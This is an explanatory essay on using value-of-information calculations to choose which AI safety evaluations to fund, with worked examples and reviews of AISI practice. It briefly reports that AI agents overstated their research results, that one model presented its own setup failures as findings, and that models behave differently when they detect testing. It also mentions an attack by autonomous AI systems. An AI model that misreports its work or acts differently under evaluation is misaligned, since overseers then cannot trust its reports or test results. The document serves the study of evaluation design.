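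Ranges that are too narrow are a particular problem for VOI. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent all losses. Human experts think the loss will be $5 million with 90% probability and $105 million with 10% probability, an average of $15 million. Without more information, the precaution is not worth buying, but perfect information would be worth $8.5 million, because it gives a 10% chance of saving $85 million. If simulated experts are sure that the loss will be between $8 million and $12 million, the EVPI is zero, and an analyst who relied on them would conclude that no research was worthwhile.

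One advantage of simulated experts for VOI is that an analyst can easily rerun them. *Scalable Delphi (2026)*, which develops a similar method, argues that this makes it practical to use structured risk estimates widely. An analyst can also remove one piece of evidence and see how the estimates change. This resembles part of an EVSI calculation, which needs to know how a study's result would change the probabilities. But it only shows how a language model responds to the evidence, and the model may give that evidence too much or too little weight.

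### Could newer AI systems do the work?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and newer systems may need less human help. The research group Epoch AI has tested this on its staff's regular tasks, using its usual standards for that work. In October 2026, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a further round in November, none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

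The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that takes judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A similar mistake in a risk model could be to treat missing crime statistics as evidence that there are few attackers.

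Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness in AI agents doing research. They tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results, so someone has to check the work.

Epoch's standard is whether an AI model can do the task without help, which is stricter than a risk analyst needs. An analyst can save time with an AI that writes the simulation code, collects incident reports and drafts the first estimates. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts. But if judgment and checking take half an analyst's time, automating everything else can at most double the number of risk models the analyst builds. Newer AI systems therefore probably reduce the shortage but don't eliminate it.

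### Why an uncertainty ranking is not VOI

Once a risk model exists, an analyst can calculate which factor contributes most to the uncertainty about the total. Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index, which compares the distribution of losses before and after learning a factor's true value:

δ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | x) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the annual loss y, f(y | x) is the distribution after the analyst learns that the factor equals x, and E averages over the possible values of x. The index is zero if learning the factor's value would not change the distribution, and approaches one as the change gets larger.

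The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage contributed about equally, so ranking them did not identify a clear priority for research. This may be partly due to the simulated experts, who supplied most of the ranges and applied uncertainty less consistently than the human experts did. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

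Even a clear ranking would not be a ranking by VOI, because it contains no decision. Suppose again that a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent all losses. Ordinary attacks will cost either $2 million or $10 million a year, with equal probability. There is also a 5% chance that an attack will spread widely and cost another $100 million. The average loss is $11 million, so given what is known now, the precaution is not worth buying.

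| Uncertain factor | Borgonovo's index | Expected loss after learning it | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ordinary attacks | 0.50 | $7 million or $15 million | 0 |
| Whether an attack spreads | 0.095 | $6 million or $106 million | $4.3 million |

The cost of ordinary attacks has by far the higher index because it affects the loss every year, but nothing learned about that cost could ever justify a $20 million precaution. Learning whether an attack will spread changes the decision in 5% of cases and saves $86 million each time.

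In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that maximize "the value of information", meaning those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the term in a similar way. Murray and colleagues also suggest finding the factor that matters most for the upper end of the risk estimate. In the example, this would correctly rank the spread of an attack first. But if the precaution cost $120 million, learning about the spread would also be worth nothing.

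To turn the risk model into a VOI calculation, an analyst has to add options and their effects. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so they cannot be used to estimate the effect of safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get this access.

Suppose safeguards cost $30 million a year and would prevent 60% of the losses that AI adds. They are worth the money if those losses exceed $50 million a year. If human experts put the losses at $400 million and simulated experts put them at $40 million, the disagreement matters because only the higher estimate justifies the safeguards. If the estimates are $5 billion and $500 million, both justify the safeguards, so resolving the disagreement would not change the decision. An analyst who defines the decision first may therefore need far fewer expert estimates.

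### Harms that nobody has listed

The examples in the methodology paper give 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. The researchers narrowed these down by favoring attacks that were common in the past and removing unrealistic ones. All nine scenarios they modeled start with a human attacker. Experts had suggested that an AI agent could itself be the attacker, but Murray and colleagues thought such novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

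The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems does not fit any of the nine scenarios. A VOI calculation based on those scenarios would therefore have assigned no value to a test for this behavior. One incident does not, however, prove the researchers wrong about the share of total losses.

Somebody had at least thought of the danger in that case. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic harms into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Unimagined harms are less of a problem in medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it.

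Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to imagine more of the possible harms from AI. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The decision-maker adds the result to the total risk, and the process repeats with a new story. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb attack on Atlanta.

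An analyst who skips this process might still think of some of the scenarios. Let λ be how often a catastrophe happens per year, ξ its average cost, and π the probability that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of the annual loss is then too low by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For a $10 billion catastrophe that happens once in 50 years, and a 30% chance of thinking of it anyway, the formula gives $140 million a year. It assumes that the underwriters are right on average, which is hard to check for something that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate this way may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined. Each round costs money, and the benefits are probably greatest in the early rounds.

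The $140 million is an error in the estimated risk, not a VOI.

Unlisted harms also weaken the rule that no study can be worth more than the EVPI. In the safeguards example, the EVPI is 0.57 units at a 3% prior. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model is dangerous in a way nobody has thought of, with the same loss of 20 units, and that strong safeguards would prevent this too. If the two dangers never occur together, the total probability of danger is 4% and the EVPI is 0.76 units. A developer who rejected a broad study priced at 0.65 units because it exceeded 0.57 would have used too low a limit.

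The developer could add an entry for "other dangers" and guess its probability, as Fenwick and colleagues advise for anything nobody has measured. This helps with choosing precautions, because some of them also work against dangers nobody has named. It helps much less with choosing studies, because calculating an EVSI requires the probability that a study would detect the danger, and nobody can estimate that with any confidence for a danger they cannot describe. VOI estimates will therefore tend to undervalue open-ended testing relative to tests for listed dangers. A funder could reasonably reserve part of its budget for open-ended testing without a VOI estimate.

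## Choosing among AI evaluations with simplified calculations

The rest of the budget would go to tests for known dangers. Few evaluators have time to build a full risk model for each one, but a simpler calculation may be enough to rank the tests. Each of the five simplified calculations below leaves out something a full VOI calculation needs.

| Simplified form | What the analyst still has to supply | What it leaves out |
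|---|---|---|
| Ask which result would change which decision | The decision and its options | Probabilities, values and test errors |
| Compare the EVPI with the cost of the test | A prior and an action threshold | The test's error rates |
| Try a range of action thresholds | A prior and the test's error rates | An agreed value for the outcome |
| Score uncertainties on agreed scales | Expert scores | Predictions of what each option would lead to |
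| Calculate the EVSI for a small deployment | Every input, but for that deployment only | Consequences beyond the deployment |

### Three tests and a budget for two

Suppose a developer can spend 0.2 units on testing before a release, where one unit is the cost of strong safeguards. It can choose from three tests that cost 0.1 units each.

- **Test A** is the test from the safeguards example. The danger has a prior of 3%, and the test detects 53% of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of 5%.
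- **Test B** would settle whether the model poses a different danger, which has a prior of 0.1%.
- **Test C** has a result that everyone already knows, because every recent model has passed it.

Each danger would cause a loss of 20 units and needs its own strong safeguards, which cause a loss of 1 unit. The action threshold for each danger is therefore 5%.

### Asking what a result would change

In the simplest version, the developer lists the possible results of each test and what it would do after each one. It drops any test whose results would all lead to the same action, which eliminates test C. It keeps tests A and B because a positive result on either would lead it to use strong safeguards. The developer would therefore spend its whole budget on A and B.

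In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that before anyone builds a test, evaluators specify which decisions depend on the result, then work out the threats, the abilities those threats require, and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year, one jurisdiction, and attackers who already work at the facility. Evaluators can then drop nuclear scenarios if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, and skip tests of researching a target from outside, because an insider already knows the target. One ability worth testing is moving undetected from one computer to another inside the network.

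Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the danger level at the design stage, because a dispute then does much less damage than one after the results are in. Rules fixed in advance, such as Anthropic's capability thresholds, serve the same purpose.

This check can overturn a much more elaborate calculation. Vishal Srivastava's *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* uses entirely synthetic figures to calculate VOI for pilots of several business uses of AI.

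| Proposed use | Cost of pilot | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds after human approval | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 |
| Knowledge assistant | $70,000 | $227,354 | $226,455 |
| Recommend refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 |
| Reconciliation tool | $60,000 | $111,678 | $110,154 |
| Issue refunds automatically | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 |

The pilot in the top row has the highest EVSI, $335,104, which is more than twice the pilot's cost, and an earlier version of Srivastava's software recommended funding it. But the company's risk rules would forbid full-scale use even if the pilot went perfectly. Because no result could change the decision, the EVSI figure is not a reason to run the pilot. Srivastava now recommends redesigning the proposal first.

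This form is weak because it ignores probability. Almost any test has some conceivable result that would change a decision, so the method may remove few tests from a long list. People may also be wrong about how they would react to a result, as some of the forecasters were.

Looking at tests one at a time can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one set of safeguards protects against two independent dangers, each with a prior of 8%. A perfect test that rules out one danger still leaves an 8% chance of the other, which is above the threshold, so the developer would keep the safeguards and either test alone is worth nothing. Together, the tests would rule out both dangers 85% of the time and save the cost of the safeguards, so the pair is worth 0.85 units. This could easily happen with protections for a model's weights, which guard against several dangers.

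### Discarding tests that cost more than the EVPI

The next form needs a prior and an action threshold, but no error rates. In units of safeguard cost, with p as the prior and T as the threshold, the EVPI is:

- p × (1/T − 1) if p is below T, because perfect information would reveal the cases that need safeguards
- 1 − p if p is above T, because it would reveal the cases that don't

The developer drops any test that costs more than this, multiplied by the number of similar releases for which the result will stay valid.

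For test B, the EVPI is 0.001 × 19 = 0.019 units. The test costs 0.1 units, so the developer should drop it, however accurate it is. Even a perfect test would be worth its cost only if the result held for at least six releases. For the danger that test A checks for, the EVPI is 0.57 units, so the developer should buy test A and keep the 0.1 units saved on test B for something else.

In Srivastava's table, the same rule excludes the pilot of automatic refunds, whose EVPI is less than half its cost. The EVSI for each of the five pilots is at least 96% of the EVPI, so using EVPI instead would have led to the same choices. The two figures are close because the pilots measure ordinary costs over many transactions and leave little uncertainty.

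AI evaluations are unlikely to come so close. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and a model could behave worse than anything testers find. The EVPI check can therefore rule out a test, but passing it doesn't show that a test is worth buying. Test A, for example, provides 44% of the EVPI. If it cost 0.3 units, it would pass the check and still leave the developer 0.05 units worse off.

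Health economists have made a similar check simple enough for a spreadsheet. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for countries where analysts lack the time or models for a full VOI calculation. The user enters a range for an uncertain quantity, such as the share of patients who respond to treatment, and estimates how the benefits and costs of a health programme vary with it. The spreadsheet finds the "trigger" value at which the programme stops being worthwhile. It then adds up the losses across the values where the programme isn't worthwhile, weighted by their probability.

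In one invented example, about 10% of patients are expected to respond, and the trigger is 7%. The programme would prevent the loss of 1,868 years of healthy life on average, compared with 1,500 if its budget were spent elsewhere, so it looks worthwhile by 368 years. Learning the true response rate would save another 59 years, worth at most $17,800 at the assumed $300 per year. A trial that cost more would not be worth funding for that country alone.

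The method can also rank studies in a surprising order. For HIV self-testing in Malawi, Woods and colleagues found that a one-year study of what the programme costs would save 67,000 years of healthy life. A study of how well the programme works would save 12,000, and only if the programme went ahead in the meantime. An AI developer might likewise learn more from measuring how often its safeguards block legitimate users than from another test of the model's abilities, because the downsides of safeguards also affect the threshold.

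### Trying a range of action thresholds

If people dispute the 5% threshold, the developer can repeat the calculation for every threshold that someone involved would defend and check whether the same tests still rank highest. The table keeps the cost of safeguards at 1 unit and varies the loss. The figures for B are upper limits.

| Action threshold | Loss | Test A | Test B, at most | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
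| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0.099 | 0 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.223 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.249 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0 |

The ranking is the same for thresholds between 2% and 10%, so advisers who disagree about the loss by a factor of five can still agree that A comes first. They may disagree about whether to run it, because its benefit on a single release covers its cost of 0.1 units only for thresholds between about 1.7% and 9.5%, and so not at 10%.

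At thresholds below about 1.6%, B can be worth more than A. At 0.1%, the developer should use strong safeguards against the danger A tests for, whatever the result of A, while B is worth up to ten times its cost. For a danger that could kill many people, a threshold of 0.1% is at least as plausible as one of 5%, so the main risk of this form is using too narrow a range of thresholds. Using a single threshold for all dangers can also mislead. If A tests for fraud and B for help with biological weapons, the developer might reasonably apply 5% to A and 0.1% to B, in which case it should buy both tests.

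Changing the threshold also changes which result matters. At 5% and 10%, the developer would use standard safeguards without a test, so all of A's value comes from positive results. At 2%, it would use strong safeguards without a test, so all the value comes from negative results that allow it to remove them. This makes the test's value at 2% much more sensitive to its detection rate. If A detected only 30% of dangerous models, it would still repay its cost at a 5% threshold. But a negative result would leave a 2.2% chance of danger, so at a 2% threshold the developer would keep strong safeguards after either result, and the test would be worth nothing.

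There is good reason to doubt negative results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to recognize when they are being tested and to behave differently than in real use. Current tests are weakest at ruling out a danger, which is what a cautious developer needs them to do.

Changing the prior can also reverse the ranking. At a 5% threshold, B's upper limit is 19 times its prior. If an adviser puts the probability of B's danger at 2% instead of 0.1%, the limit rises from 0.019 to 0.38 units, and B is worth more than A if it achieves at least about two-thirds of that limit. If B is only as accurate as A, it is worth 0.148 units, which is less than A but more than B costs, so the developer should spend the whole budget on A and B. Only C is worthless at every prior and threshold. A twentyfold disagreement about the prior is small compared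 with the gap between the forecasters' two camps.

### Scoring uncertainties on agreed scales

When nobody will commit to a prior, experts may still be willing to give scores. *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales* (Runge, Rushing and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use such scores early in a decision, before anyone has predicted what each option would lead to. The method splits the EVPI into the size of the uncertainty and its relevance to the decision. Experts score each on a scale made for the purpose, and the analyst multiplies the scores.

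The method grew out of work on bird conservation. The US Geological Survey's *Research Priorities for Migratory Birds Under Climate Change* describes how its researchers worked with staff of the Fish and Wildlife Service, which buys land to protect migratory birds. They scored hypotheses about climate change by how large the uncertainty was, how relevant it was to buying land, and how feasible it would be to reduce. The effect of rising temperatures on where birds live was a high priority. Rushing, Rubenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Using value of information to prioritize research needs for migratory bird management*, report that the timing of seasonal events and the distance birds migrate were low priorities. Answers to those questions would have less effect on which land to buy, though scientists may find the questions just as interesting.

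In *Using constructed value of information to evaluate research needs*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2025) applied the newer version to seven assumptions behind a plan to promote conservation through farmers' business advisers. They multiplied the scores for uncertainty and relevance, but showed separately how easily research could reduce each uncertainty. This separation would suit AI evaluations, where a very important question may have no good test.

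Suppose the developer's experts score the three tests from 0 to 3.

| Test | Uncertainty | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The scores give the right order for a 5% threshold but the wrong relative values. A is three times as valuable as B according to the scores, but its EVPI is 30 times as high. If B cost a third as much as A, the two would look like equally good value for money based on the scores, even though B would cost 0.033 units and be worth at most 0.019.

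Conservation Gateway, a Nature Conservancy website, suggests checking whether everyone would agree that a 4 is twice as good as a 2. If not, multiplying the scores makes little sense. To address this, Runge and colleagues call for ratio scales, on which a 4 is supposed to mean twice as much as a 2. A group that scores by instinct from 0 to 3 can still multiply its scores, but they lack the proportionality that justifies doing so.

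Scores also depend on how experts handle their own doubts. Davis, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *Constructed value of information with iterative scoring and parametric uncertainty*, asked experts to score 13 hypotheses about why American kestrels, a small falcon, are declining. Each expert had 100 points to spread over the possible scores, and often divided them between two neighboring ones. The researchers then simulated the results if each expert had to pick a single score. In a third of the cases across both rounds of scoring, the priority differed in about half of the simulations. In the example above, an expert who hesitates between 1 and 2 for test B's uncertainty would double its product by choosing 2 rather than 1.

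Scores can also mislead if experts take "relevance" to mean how serious the danger is. Relevance has to mean that the answer could change what the developer does. A severe danger with a prior of 20% would score highly on both scales, even though test A is worth nothing at that prior and a 5% threshold. The forecasters' measure of belief change has the same weakness.

An expert can avoid most of these problems by estimating two quantities on natural scales: how often the result would change the choice, and how much better the new choice would be on average. For test A the estimates are 6.7% of the time and 3.7 units, which multiply to 0.249. For test B they are at most 0.1% and 19 units, which multiply to at most 0.019. An expert who can choose between a 1 and a 3 can probably also choose between "one time in a thousand" and "one time in fifteen", which is much more informative.

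### Calculating EVSI for a small deployment

The last form keeps every input but narrows the decision enough that people can supply them all. The analyst picks a limited use of an AI system, states what is uncertain and how a trial would measure it, works out which results would lead to wider use, and averages the gains over all possible results.

In Srivastava's main example, a company uses AI to handle refunds and wants to expand from 300 to 1,644 cases a day. One request in 100 is unsafe and costs $200 if nobody stops it, so without checks the company would lose $1,200,120 a year at the larger volume. It will accept a loss of at most $300,000, so reviewers must stop 75% of unsafe requests. The company thinks they stop about 70%, but is unsure. It can test them by planting 59 fake unsafe requests and counting how many they catch. If they catch at least 46, the company's revised estimate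 exceeds 75% and it may expand, which brings an operating gain of $1.5 million before losses. The EVSI of this trial is $364,648, and Srivastava gives an EVPI of $1,139,964.

Most of the gap between the trial's value and the EVPI arises because the EVPI calculation ignores the company's limit on losses. Expansion would be profitable even if the reviewers caught nothing, so a fully informed company that ignored the limit would expand in every case. The EVPI is the average profit from doing so, which is $1.5 million minus expected losses of $360,036. If the company kept to the limit, perfect information would be worth only about $420,000, and the trial would provide most of that. A developer bound by a safety policy should likewise calculate the EVPI under that policy, or it will overestimate the most its tests could be worth.

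A small deployment also makes some questions easy to answer. If reviewers catch all 59 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that they stop at least 95% of such requests. Waiting for real ones would take longer, because the company would have to process 7,211 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing 59. But to show that safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 planted attempts without a miss.

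People may wrongly apply the answer from this form to a larger decision. At 300 cases a day, the refund company would lose $219,000 a year even without reviewers, which is within its limit. A successful pilot at that volume would therefore not show whether the reviewers could handle 1,644 cases a day. The present team can check at most 600 cases a day, so at the higher volume it would stop only 31% of unsafe requests.

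Rare users create a similar problem for AI releases. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to misuse a model. A trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including one of them, while a release to a million users would include about 100. A developer can use a trial to estimate the value of a test for nuisance errors or false alarms, but a trial in which no one misuses the model is very weak evidence about catastrophic misuse.

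Srivastava's software passes its own checks, but nobody has yet shown that its thresholds suit a real organization. The example shows that one author could do the calculation for a bounded use of AI with invented inputs, but not how well companies would estimate those inputs.

### How institutes and developers choose

No AI safety institute or frontier developer appears to have published a VOI calculation for choosing its evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has explained its choices in the most detail. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that AISI cannot test every released model, and limits AISI's initial scope to significant, plausible risks that AISI or its partners have the expertise to test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that AISI generally focuses on "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm". AISI also favors areas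 where government has special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work. *Our Research Agenda* adds threats to national security and risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens.

These criteria cover some of what VOI measures. More severe harm lowers the action threshold, and avoiding duplication rules out tests like C. But potential harm alone is a poor guide to a test's value, because the developer may need precautions whatever the test finds. AISI can reasonably defend using these criteria because it does not decide on releases itself. It informs governments and developers who make many different decisions, so to estimate VOI it would have to ask them what they would do with each result.

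Developers choose evaluations largely based on the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI evaluations, points out that these policies rely on accurate tests. The policies specify which results would change which decisions, but not which of several tests for the same threshold is worth its cost.

Evaluators come closest to VOI in how they order their tests. AISI describes three tiers. The first is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, AISI moves on to tests with more human work, which take another one to two weeks, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of intensive work by experts. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, recommends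 that regulators follow a similar sequence. EU law requires regulators to choose the least burdensome of equally effective tests and to avoid burdens that clearly outweigh the benefit.

Its example compares three tests of whether AI can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the vulnerable code, so failure is reassuring but success means little. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness, so a regulator must decide how much effectiveness it needs before it can rule any of them out. A VOI calculation would base that decision on what the regulator might do with the result.

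The three-test example shows when an inexpensive first test is worth running. Suppose a screening test costs 0.01 units and flags 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, and that its errors are independent of test A's. If the developer runs A only on flagged models, its average testing cost falls from 0.1 to 0.071 units, while the value of the information falls only from 0.249 to 0.239, so the net gain rises from 0.149 to 0.168. If the screen flags just 70% of dangerous models, the net gain is 0.109, and the developer would do better to run A straight away. Screening first is better only if the screen flags more than about 83% of dangerous models. To make this choice, AISI would need to know how well its cheaper tests predict the results of the expensive ones, which it calls an open question.

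Evaluators also have to decide how long to run a test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a tool that ends a run once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be what matters.

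The tool is designed for precision, which is not quite the same as VOI. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model solved more than half of a set of tasks. If the estimate is 5% to 25%, more runs are unlikely to change the decision, even though the range is wide. A much narrower estimate of 48% to 52% would still leave the decision open. An evaluator could save more by requiring less precision when the estimate is further from the threshold.

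### Do simple scores hide judgments?

One objection to all these shortcuts, and to scores in particular, is that they make contestable judgments look like arithmetic. A product of 9 doesn't show who chose the scale, what a 3 meant or whether the experts agreed. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, supports part of this objection. It accepts that such scales can rank uncertainties, but finds no theoretically justified way to combine categories defined in words.

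Defenders of scoring can reply that a committee choosing tests by discussion makes the same judgments without writing them down. If it picks the danger with the greatest potential for harm, it is in effect treating every danger as equally probable and every test as equally accurate, which few members would accept if asked. With written scores, an expert who sees that test B received a 1 for uncertainty can argue for a 2, and everyone can see what difference the change makes.

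This is a good reason to write the judgments down, but not to multiply them. A committee may also defer to a number more readily than to a colleague's opinion, so a bad score could do more damage than a bad discussion. It is safer to record a probability and a threshold for each test, along with who supplied them, and to use scores only to sort a long list. For test B at a 5% threshold, advisers who all estimate the probability of danger at below about 0.5% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the test isn't worth buying for a single release at any of their estimates. If one adviser instead estimates 2%, the committee knows it needs to discuss that probability.
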